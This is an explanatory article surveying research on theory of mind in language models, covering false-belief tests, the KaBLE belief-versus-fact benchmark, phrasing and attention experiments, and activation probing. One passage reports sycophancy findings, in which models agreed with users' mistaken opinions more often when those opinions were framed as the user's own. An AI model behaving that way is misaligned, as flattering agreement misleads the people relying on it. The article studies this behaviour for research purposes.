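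The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three programs of increasing sophistication. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. Its scores rose as the programs became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly.

Sohail and colleagues also tried to find out how the players chose. They took several mathematical models of a player from earlier research, fitted each to the recorded choices, and compared how well they predicted those choices. In the employer game, the same model best predicted the choices of both people and GPT-5. It describes a player who considers how their own moves will change the employer's expectations. When the researchers used it to simulate new games, it reproduced people's behaviour well, but the simulated GPT-5 changed its move in 43% of rounds, while the real one did so in 53%, so the model had missed something about how GPT-5 played.

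These games have no fact questions, so they can't measure the gap between fact and belief questions. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the models received a record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three or four seconds. GPT-5's advantage may partly come from these differences.

### Do equal scores mean the same thing?

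All these comparisons assume that a test measures the same ability in a model as in a person. There are several reasons to doubt this.

A model may have seen the test in training, so Street and colleagues used new stories and kept them private when they first released their results. Strachan and colleagues wrote new versions of the published tests they used, and the models mostly scored about as well on these, although GPT-3.5 did worse on new stories about tactless remarks. Memorised answers are therefore a poor explanation for most of the successes of 2023 and 2024. But Street and colleagues published their stories in January 2026, so the same test would be weaker evidence about a model trained since then.

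Similar scores can also come from different processes. In EPITOME's task on indirect requests, a character might say "it's cold in here" in a room with a broken heater. People were less likely to interpret this as a request if the speaker knew the heater was broken. GPT-3 classified every such remark as a request, whatever the speaker knew, and scored 50%. People scored 62%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

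Strachan and colleagues suggest that even the false-belief test may pose a different problem for a model than for people, because people have to set aside their own knowledge of where the object is and a model may have no point of view of its own to set aside. But GPT-4o tends to give the object's real location on ParaphrasedToMi, which suggests that information about the real location can interfere with a model's answers too.

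*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* points out that researchers disagree about whether a model with theory of mind need only behave like people or must also compute its answers the same way. Street and colleagues argue that a different process shouldn't disqualify a model if it works reliably across many situations. On this view, GPT-3's answers about requests fail because they don't take into account what the speaker knows, regardless of how a human brain would have produced them.

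Researchers disagree about whether tests designed for people are valid for models. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) summarises the choice Kosinski posed: either the tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or models lack it and psychologists need to reconsider their tests. Ullman rejects this choice and trusts the tests for people but not for machines.

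Van Duijn and colleagues give a practical reason for treating people's scores differently from models' scores. Decades of research have linked people's scores on these tests to their everyday social abilities, but nobody yet knows what a model's score predicts. Jones and colleagues are less confident about the tests even for people, citing evidence that someone's score on one test often doesn't predict their score on another or how well they get on socially. They also note that people may use the same shortcuts as models. New tests designed for models don't solve the problem, because nobody has shown that they measure theory of mind in people either.

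Jones and colleagues therefore recommend a wide range of tests, arguing that an explanation in terms of beliefs is more useful if it predicts behaviour in many situations. GPT-4o's results on SimpleToM show the risk of relying on one kind of question, because its correct answers about what characters knew were a poor guide to whether it would predict what they did next.

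## How to test whether a model recognises a user's own false belief

A model may also have to keep track of what its user believes. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. Do I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains?" The claim is a popular myth, but the right answer is yes, because the user has just said so.

In one respect, this test is much easier for a model than predicting where Sally will look. The prompt states the user's belief, so the model can copy it without working out who saw what. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of theory of mind. Wrong answers are more interesting, because it is hard to see how a model could miss something so simple.

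### Three questions about one claim

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind called KaBLE. According to *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025), the researchers started with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half were true statements that they had checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA. The other half were false versions, made by changing a key detail. Using the sentences in 13 tasks gave 13,000 questions.

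The table shows three of the tasks. James Zou, the study's senior author, gives the claim about the brain as an example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025).

| Task | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the claim | "Is it true that humans use only 10% of their brains?" | No |
| Confirm the user's belief | "I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains. Do I believe that humans use only 10% of their brains?" | Yes |
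| Confirm another person's belief | "Mary believes that humans use only 10% of their brains. Does Mary believe that humans use only 10% of their brains?" | Yes |

If the claim were true, the first answer would change to yes and the other two would stay the same. A model that distinguishes beliefs from facts should therefore confirm that a user believes a claim as often when the claim is false as when it is true.

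The model answers "yes", "no" or "undeterminable", but it can write something first. It could explain that the claim is a myth and still answer "yes", so the format lets it both correct users and acknowledge what they believe.

### What the models scored

The version of the study published in November 2025 covers 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives separate averages for older models and newer ones (GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models). The first two rows of the table show accuracy in per cent. The last two show how much less often, in per cent, models acknowledged false beliefs than true ones.

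| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying true statements | 84.8 | 91.1 |
| Verifying false statements | 71.5 | 91.5 |
| Drop for the user's false beliefs | 38.6 | 34.3 |
| Drop for another person's false beliefs | 15.5 | 1.6 |

According to Dolan, newer models confirmed 95% of other people's false beliefs but only 62.6% of the user's. They recognised 91.5% of false statements as false, so their fact-belief gap for the user's own false beliefs was about 29 percentage points.

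Some models did far worse than the average. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of the user's true beliefs but 64.4% of the false ones. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%, far below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three options. Yet R1 answered most of the false-belief questions in ParaphrasedToMi correctly, so it can often identify what a mistaken character in a story believes.

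These results are no guide to the leading models of late 2026, because the newest models in the study date from early 2025.

### Can't separate beliefs from facts, or corrects by habit?

Zou concludes that the models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the user. Another explanation is that developers train models to correct falsehoods, so the models answer a question the user didn't ask. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a business school lecturer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, calls the mistake a "premature fact check".

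The two explanations overlap. Dolan reports that the KaBLE researchers themselves suspect the cause is training that prioritises factual accuracy and helpfulness. The remaining dispute is whether the models are unable to distinguish beliefs from facts, or can do so but often check the facts instead.

The comparison between "I" and "Mary" is the most useful evidence on this. Both prompts have the same form and contain the same false claim. A model that couldn't tell belief from truth should fail both, but newer models nearly always answered correctly about Mary. A habit of correcting users would explain the difference, since Mary isn't the user. The question is also odder in the first person, because people seldom ask others what they themselves believe. A model might take "Do I believe this?" as a request for reassurance that the belief is sound.

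Older models also acknowledged other people's false beliefs 15.5% less often than true ones. They may have had a more general problem with beliefs, one that newer models have largely overcome.

The verification results also fit the idea that models tend to correct false statements. Accuracy on false statements was 20 points higher in the newer models than in the older ones, but the drop for the user's false beliefs hardly shrank. If a model responds to a falsehood by correcting it, getting better at spotting falsehoods won't help it recognise what the user believes.

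The effect of rewording the question is harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when the question was "Do I *really* believe" the claim. Dolan suggests that models may rely on superficial patterns. But "really" often signals doubt, and a person might also take the question as an invitation to reconsider.

Results from other KaBLE tasks give the paper's interpretation some support, and a habit of correcting users can't explain them. If James knows that Mary knows something, it must be true, because nobody can know a falsehood. Some models answered such questions correctly but justified their answers inconsistently, sometimes relying on this property of knowledge and sometimes dismissing what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. These questions don't involve a mistaken user, so the confusion seems to be about what "know" means.

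Models also sometimes go along with a user's mistakes. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Seven models were more sycophantic, by 13.6% on average, when the prompt presented an opinion as the user's own than when it attributed the opinion to someone else. So "I believe" can make a model more likely to accept an error as well as more likely to reject one. The explanation from training therefore has to account for when models correct their users and when they give in.

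### A 2026 rerun with eighteen phrasings

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) reran the first-person question on ten open-weight models. They replaced "I believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "I suppose" and "I am 80% confident", and measured how much accuracy differed between true and false claims.

The difference averaged 28 points for "I believe", 49 for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". The last figure is weaker evidence against the models than its size suggests, because "remember", like "know", normally implies that what follows is true, so a model has some reason to deny that someone remembers a falsehood.

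The user's stated confidence mattered mainly at the top of the scale. When the user claimed to be between 0% and 80% confident, the five largest models scored at least 73% on both true and false claims. At 100%, their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, depending on the model. Perhaps models are more likely to correct a false claim when the user sounds certain of it.

"I seriously doubt" reversed the pattern, with models scoring about 14 points higher on false claims. This would happen if a model judged whether the doubt was correct instead of reporting it. It would say yes when the claim is false, because the user is right to doubt it, and no when the claim is true.

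The researchers then used another language model to classify 9,000 of the written explanations. In about 43% of them, the model had checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, answers with checking were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those without. Checking may not have caused the errors, because some prompts may both invite checking and be harder to answer. To test this, Nguyen and Salim changed the instructions. One version told the models that their "job is not fact checking" but answering the question about the user's stated belief. Others permitted or required checking. The table shows average accuracy on false claims, in per cent.

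| Expression | No instruction | Must check | May check | Told not to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

Adding one sentence that gave no information about the user's belief raised accuracy on the first group by 32 points. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the ability but confuse one task with another.

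The averages conceal large differences between models. These are results for "I believe", again in per cent:

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, told not to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |

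Neither size nor age explains the failures well. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, from 2026, confirmed a third of the false beliefs, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, from 2025, confirmed 79%. The failures seem to come more from how the companies trained their models than from a limit on what models can represent. Llama 3.2 3B is an exception, since it also failed to confirm most of the true beliefs.

In both studies, the right answer to the first-person question is always yes, so a program that agreed with everything would score 100%. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options and ruled out a preference for the first one, but the instruction not to check may still have made models more likely to say yes to anything. Nguyen and Salim suggest that future tests include questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would detect that tendency.

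### Turning down attention to the claim

Another experiment did control for models agreeing with everything. A language model computes each new word by giving different weights, called attention, to the earlier words. All ten models gave the false claim a larger share of attention when they went on to answer wrongly, although the difference was too small to be meaningful in one model.

Nguyen and Salim then reduced this attention while the model was writing its answer. Before the model turns its raw attention scores into weights, they added a negative number *α* to every score linking a word of the answer to a word of the claim:

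$$s'_{ij} = s_{ij} + \alpha, \qquad \alpha < 0.$$

Here *i* is a position in the answer and *j* is a position in the claim. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so an *α* of −2 cuts each claim word's weight to about 14% of its former size, before the model rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

With this setting, Llama 3.1 8B confirmed that the user held the false belief in 71% of cases, up from 59%. When asked whether the claim itself was true, where the right answer is no, its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. That drop should have been much larger if the setting had merely made the model agree more, so attention to the claim does seem to cause some of this model's mistakes. The other nine models gained at most about one point, and the smallest Llama got worse.

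Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models such as GPT and Claude, so we don't know whether the instruction would help those models. But their results suggest that many models can report a user's false belief but often check whether the claim is true instead.

### When the user doesn't say "I believe"

People usually express beliefs by stating them. Someone who says "It is raining" implies that they believe it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this paradox to test whether 12 models connect what a speaker says with what the speaker believes.

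The models judged such sentences less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than outright contradictions, as people do. They also accepted the sentences more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, which doesn't imply that the speaker believes it. Acceptance rose by 53 points when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't.

To see how the models reached these judgements, Zheng and colleagues described speakers with different evidence and beliefs. They asked the models what each speaker could say and, separately, which speakers could have said a given sentence. The answers to the two questions were often inconsistent. For example, the models answered that a speaker who has evidence of rain but believes it is dry would say only that it isn't raining, yet they also counted her among the people who might say "It is raining, but I don't believe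 that it is."

In their written reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues infer that the models recall a rule about such sentences instead of working out what the speaker believes. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, but the disagreement between the two sets of answers also supports this inference.

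## How much language statistics explain, and what would count as reasoning about minds

A program could predict text well by keeping track of what each character believes, as Kosinski argues, so the common objection that language models only predict text doesn't settle whether they have a theory of mind. The disagreement is about what a model learns in order to predict text. It may learn which words tend to follow which, including how stories like Sally-Anne usually end, or it may learn to represent who believes what and use this to predict the next word. Researchers can test how closely the answers of a model trained on text match people's answers, and whether anything inside the model represents a character's belief.

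### Knowing a language and using it

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, for instance that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" even though "cabinet" is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires formal reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a changing situation, and social reasoning.

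Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction between language and thinking on evidence from the human brain. One network of brain areas responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or think about other people's mental states. Some people with severe aphasia have lost nearly all their language but can still play chess and handle complex social situations. Mahowald and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a system that is good at language must also be good at thinking, or that a model that reasons badly must be a poor model of language.

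Language models have largely mastered the rules and patterns of English. On BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, a model trained on about as many words as a child might hear scored 86%, compared with 89% for people. Models are less consistent at understanding and using language in practice, and these skills often depend on further training.

Fact questions and belief questions both test thought, since tracking the marble's location also counts as a functional skill. Models often failed at it in ExploreToM's more complicated stories.

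The distinction also doesn't show that people learn the two skills separately. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that language and thought could develop together even if adults use different brain mechanisms for them. Mahowald and colleagues themselves note that children who gain access to language late also develop social reasoning late. They think that a model trained only on text could, in principle, acquire much of functional competence.

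### What written text leaves out

Sap and colleagues suspect that ordinary text is a poor source for learning about minds. Language models learn mostly from what they call static text, such as news articles, books and encyclopaedia entries written for a general audience. They describe four limitations:

- **Shared knowledge is missing.** Writers tend to leave out what their readers already know. They seldom explain, for example, that someone outside a room can't see what happens in it.
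- **Intentions and alternatives are hidden.** If someone answers the question "Where does Taylor live?" with "Somewhere in the U.S.", a listener can infer that they don't know or don't want to say exactly where. This inference depends on what they could have said instead, which the text doesn't show.
- **There is no feedback.** In conversation, people find out immediately whether they have been clear. A model learns from every text as if all readers understood it equally well.
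- **Most text centres on one protagonist.** Writers are more likely to describe the main character's thoughts than anyone else's.

The last point fits GPT-3's better results on SocialIQa questions about the main character. However, Sap and colleagues present the whole account as speculation and did not test it by training models on different kinds of text. Later models have learned from much the same kinds of text and often do better on first-order beliefs, though their further training may be partly responsible.

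Text also contains some direct evidence about beliefs, in words such as "think" and "know". Children's exposure to such words is linked to the development of their theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* discusses a proposal to train models on text with and without these words and compare their scores on theory-of-mind tests. The comparison would show more directly what the words contribute.

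### How GPT-3 compared with people

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022), Trott, Jones and colleagues used GPT-3 to test the theory that people learn to attribute beliefs partly through exposure to language. GPT-3 has no social experience, so if it answered false-belief questions as people do, language alone might be enough to produce this behaviour.

They wrote 12 new stories, so GPT-3 could not have memorised them. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket while Sean either watches or is out of the room. Each story had 16 versions, making 192 passages in all. The versions also differed in which place the text mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence, which stopped before naming a place, said that Sean "thinks the book is in the" or "goes to get the book from the". Every version mentioned both places twice, so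 a program couldn't do well just by naming the first or last place mentioned.

The researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two places:

$$\text{log odds} = \log p(\text{start}) - \log p(\text{end}).$$

Here "start" is the object's original location and "end" is its final one. A positive value means that the model favours the original location.

GPT-3 favoured the original location more when Sean had not seen the object being moved, so it was sensitive to what he knew. It favoured the correct location in 74.5% of the passages, compared with 82.7% for people. Jones and colleagues later included these scores in EPITOME.

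The size of this difference is uncertain, because the human score leaves out people who failed the check on the object's locations. GPT-3 passed that check on 86% of items. When the researchers included everyone who had named one of the two locations, people scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. Trott and colleagues consider the original, higher score a better estimate for attentive people, because most wrong answers on the check named neither location.

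Scores also differed between versions of GPT-3. OpenAI had tuned the main version tested to follow instructions, so it had not learned only by predicting ordinary text. When the researchers took each model's most probable next word as its answer, the tuned version scored 73.4% and the original Davinci scored 60.4%.

### Do people's answers go beyond the model's predictions?

Trott and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3's predictions could account for people's answers. They first fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a person will name the original location:

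$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{start}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{LogOdds} + \beta_2\,\text{Cue} + \beta_3\,\text{First} + \beta_4\,\text{Recent}.$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds that a person names the original location. *LogOdds* is GPT-3's log odds for the same passage, *Cue* is the wording of the final sentence, and *First* and *Recent* are the locations the text mentions first and last. The full model also allows for differences between stories.

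They then added a term for whether the character had seen the move, and measured how much this improved the fit:

$$\chi^2 = 2\left(\log L_{\text{with}} - \log L_{\text{without}}\right).$$

Here *L* is the probability of people's actual answers under each version of the statistical model. If GPT-3's predictions already reflected everything people infer from whether Sean saw the move, the new term would barely improve the fit, and chance would produce a value above about 3.8 only one time in 20. The value was 30.4, so people's answers depended on what the character knew in a way that GPT-3's predictions did not capture.

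This result shows that GPT-3's predictions are not enough to explain people's answers, but a better model trained on text might explain more. The test also can't show that people and GPT-3 use different processes, because a model that reasoned the same way people do, but less reliably, would also leave some of people's answers unexplained.

GPT-3 fell short of people even though it learned from over 200 billion words, while children encounter an estimated 30 to 110 million by the age of ten. People therefore probably draw on something besides language statistics, such as social experience or an innate ability. GPT-3's partial success is also weaker evidence about what children can learn from language, because they hear far less of it and might not be able to learn as much.

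### The same stories in 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 41 open-weight models. Only 14 were reliably sensitive to what the character knew. The best, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3. The average was 56.4%, not far above chance. No model's predictions fully accounted for people's answers.

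Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a clear effect once the analysis accounted for size. Several larger models, with about 70 billion parameters, did no better than the best of the 41. Trott and colleagues excluded the leading closed models because their makers reveal too little about the training. The results are therefore better evidence of what models can learn from text than of how well the best models of 2026 would do.

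Both people and models were more likely to name the original location when the final sentence used "thinks" than when it used "goes to get". This effect was about as large in people as it was on average in the models. But whether the character had seen the move affected people more than it affected any of the models. Language statistics could therefore explain the size of the "thinks" effect in people, but not the effect of what the character saw.

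The "thinks" effect may occur because people often use the word when a belief is doubtful or false. If John is clearly right that the wine is in the fridge, people would more naturally say that he knows it is there. A model can learn this pattern from text without working out what John saw.

### Why larger models can do worse on true beliefs

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the same passages to 17 open-weight models and reported results for true and false beliefs separately. The table shows percentage accuracy for four sizes of OLMo 2, from one to 32 billion parameters, at the end of its main training on text and before any instruction tuning.

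| Belief | Final sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False | "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True | "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True | "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |

After "goes to get", the 7B model nearly always named the object's real location, whatever the character had seen. After "thinks", the 13B model usually named the original location, so it scored very high on false beliefs and very low on true ones.

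A calculation separates such biases from sensitivity to what the character saw. The score for each wording is the percentage accuracy on false beliefs plus that on true beliefs, minus 100. A program whose answers don't depend on what the character saw scores zero, whichever location it picks more often. After "goes to get", the four models, from smallest to largest, score 2, 4, 44 and 58. After "thinks", they score 4, 25, 13 and 33. People's overall accuracy of 82.7% corresponds to a score of about 65.

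The largest OLMo model was much more sensitive to what the character saw than the smallest was. But the two larger models also tended to answer as if the character was wrong, especially after the word "thinks". This tendency can make a model worse on true beliefs even as it gets better at distinguishing true-belief stories from false-belief stories.

Across the 17 models, instruction tuning partly corrected the effect of wording, but reasoning training strengthened it. Reasoning models also did worse on true beliefs, much as o3-mini did on ParaphrasedToMi. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues scored the models by the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models apparently couldn't reason before they answered.

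OLMo 2's training text is public, and the researchers confirmed that it did not contain these stories. They also tested copies of the model saved during training. The model scored over 80% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP after seeing 0.05% of its training text, but did better than chance on false beliefs only after 12.5%. The researchers describe this as about 25 times longer, but 12.5% is 250 times 0.05%.

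Either way, the model learned grammar long before it could answer questions about false beliefs. This supports Mahowald and colleagues' point that mastering the form of a language doesn't automatically bring social reasoning. But it is weak evidence that the two depend on separate mechanisms, since a model might take longer to learn a harder task.

### A weak test, or knowledge learned from language?

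If a model trained on text matched people on all these stories, its score alone would not show why. The test might be weak, with some unnoticed pattern in the stories giving away the answers, or language might contain enough information about minds for the model to learn to attribute beliefs.

Trott, Jones and colleagues describe two opposite responses to this problem. One is the "duck test", which judges a system by its behaviour and is named after the saying that whatever looks, swims and quacks like a duck probably is one. Researchers have used success on false-belief tests as evidence that infants and apes can represent beliefs, so on this view similar success by language models should count as evidence that they can too.

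The other response, "axiomatic rejection", is to deny from the start that a program without a body or social life could attribute beliefs, and to conclude that any test it passes must be flawed. The drawback is that no behaviour could then count as evidence of the ability. Ullman's view is that a test can be valid for people but not for machines. Researchers who accept this can keep the test, but they have to find out how the machine reaches its answers.

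Research on animals faces a similar problem. An ape that seems to understand what others can see may only have learned a rule about their visible behaviour. Trott and colleagues favour Marta Halina's proposal to test many situations that look different but have the same effect on what someone knows. For example, closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head can all prevent someone from seeing. An animal that responds to all three in the same way is more likely to understand what they have in common.

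By this standard, GPT-4's results in the tests by Shapira and colleagues were mixed. It usually accounted for what a character had been told, but not for what the character could see through a transparent container.

Both explanations can be partly right. The way people use "thinks" carries information about beliefs, but a model that relies too heavily on the word can pass a false-belief test without using information about what the character saw.

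### Decoding beliefs from inside a model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did this with Mistral-7B, a small instruction-tuned model. In one of their stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers gave the model the story followed by a statement about the milk:

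| Statement | True in reality? | True for Noor if she saw the swap? | True for Noor if she didn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk. | yes | yes | no |
| The pitcher contains oat milk. | no | no | yes |

They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to decode from the activations whether a statement was true in reality and whether it was true for Noor. A probe calculates

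$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

where *p* is the probability that the statement is true from the chosen point of view, *x* is a set of activations, and *w* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns. Each probe used one attention head, a part of the model that transfers information between words.

Many attention heads contained information about whether the statement was true in reality. Most were no better than chance for predicting the character's belief, but some in the middle of the model gave more than 80% accuracy.

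You can't tell whether Noor would agree with the statement if you know only which milk it mentions or only whether she saw the swap. You have to combine the two. A probe of this kind only adds up weighted numbers, so it can't do this by itself, and the model must have done at least some of the combining. The model could still have used a cruder method than representing Noor's belief, such as matching "does not see" with the kind of milk.

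### Changing the activations

Even if a probe can decode a belief, the model may not use that information to answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore changed the activations while the model was answering questions:

$$x' = x + \alpha s\theta.$$

Here *θ* is the direction of the change, *s* is how much the activations normally vary in that direction, and *α* sets the strength of the change. If changing the activations in a meaningful direction changes the model's answers, but a random change doesn't, the answers depend on the activations in that meaningful direction. The table shows Mistral's accuracy in per cent on questions about what a character believes.

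| Direction of the change | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "true in reality" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "true for the character but false in reality" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

The last change doubled the accuracy on false beliefs. Zhu and colleagues had found the direction in the third row by decoding the character's belief, but intervening by pushing the activations along it made almost no difference. They suggest that the model's stronger representation of reality may have overpowered it.

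The most effective direction may also have biased the model toward answering as if the character were mistaken. Mistral's true-belief accuracy fell by ten points, but it answered both questions correctly for far more stories, so this bias can't explain the whole gain. The bias is a more serious concern for DeepSeek-7B, the other model tested, because its false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74% but the share of stories with both answers right rose only from 37% to 38%.

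Changes made using the direction found for belief questions also had some effect on other kinds of question. Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40% when it had to predict what a character would do, and from 22% to 38% when it had to infer a belief from an action. On the second task, however, its true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 73%. These results are some evidence that the different tasks draw on a common representation.

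Kouwenhoven and colleagues used a similar method to study the word "thinks". They calculated the average difference between OLMo 2's activations for sentences with "thinks" and with "goes to get", then added it to the activations for other stories. For sentences with "goes to get", this made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effect. The intervention changed how strongly the model favored answers in which the character is mistaken, without adding information about what the character saw. An intervention can therefore show that some activations affect a model's answers, but it doesn't establish what those activations represent.

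### How a model links a character, an object and its contents

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out a sequence of steps by which models answer simple questions about beliefs. Their main example is Llama 3 70B, and they report results for two other models as well. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. If asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model does the following:

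1. **Mark the order.** It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second in the story.
2. **Link them.** At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for the person and container that go with it, in this case the second person and second container.
3. **Find the right drink.** It uses the marks for Carla and the cup to find the matching entry, which identifies the answer as the second drink.
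4. **Retrieve the word.** It uses the mark for the second drink to go back and retrieve "coffee".

The researchers call the last two steps "lookbacks" because the model returns to information it stored earlier. They tested these steps by copying activations from one story into another. The right answer was coffee, the second drink, in the original story and tea, the first drink, in the other. They copied the activations at the final position of the prompt, just before the model answers.

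A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. When the researchers copied activations from after layer 56, Llama's answer changed to "tea", so by then the activations contained the answer itself. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. The researchers had evidently transferred the mark for "first drink", which Llama then used to look up a drink in the original story.

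The intervention tested a precise prediction about how the model would use this mark, including an answer that would otherwise be hard to explain. Decoding might have found the mark in the activations, but would not have shown what the mark did.

Some stories also specify whether one character can see what the other does. If Bob can see Carla, the model uses another mark to retrieve information about her actions and add it to what Bob knows. Researchers had to build separate records for each character into earlier systems, but these models learned to connect information with characters during training.

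It is debatable whether this amounts to representing beliefs. The four steps link a person, a container and a drink, which a model would also need to do to answer the factual question of who filled which container. Only the additional mark deals with what one person knows about another's actions, and the story states directly who can see whom. Each character either knows what a container holds or has no idea, so none has a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also works on BigToM, which does include false beliefs. But they analysed only questions the models answered correctly, so their results don't explain the models' failures.

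### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, attributes much of the disagreement to two different meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Suppose a person observes an action *A* and infers a mental state *M*. A model might infer the same mental state from the same action, so that its answers match people's. Or it might also use the same computation to get there:

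$$M = f_{\text{person}}(A), \qquad M' = f_{\text{model}}(A).$$

The first criterion requires *M* and *M′* to be the same, and the second also requires the two functions *f* to be the same. A still stricter criterion requires the shared computation to work like a theory, meaning that it infers people's mental states from their actions by using an understanding of how such states cause actions.

The paper illustrates the difference with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on a child's or animal's forehead and shows them a mirror. Touching their own forehead suggests that they recognise themselves. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be informative about children.

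The two criteria help explain why researchers have reached such different conclusions. Evidence that models have theory of mind mostly comes from comparing their answers with people's, as in the studies by Street and colleagues and by Strachan and colleagues. Evidence against it often comes from altered stories, such as Ullman's, which are meant to show that models reach their answers differently from people. Both sides could therefore be right about a model that matches people's answers on standard tests without reasoning as they do.

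Hu, Sosa and Ullman prefer comparing computations to comparing behaviour, because theory of mind enables too many kinds of behaviour to test them all. But psychologists disagree about what people compute. Some propose that people use a theory, others that they imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or that they infer mental states directly from visible cues. Looking inside a model doesn't solve this problem, because researchers still need to decide what would count as a representation of a belief. Prakash and colleagues can describe how Llama finds the word "coffee", but there is no equally detailed account of how people do it.

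Street and colleagues argue that requiring a model to work exactly like a person may also be too strict. Trott, Jones and colleagues cite the philosopher Ned Block's warning that we may attribute minds too freely if we judge by behaviour alone, and may exclude anything that works differently from us if our requirements are too specific.
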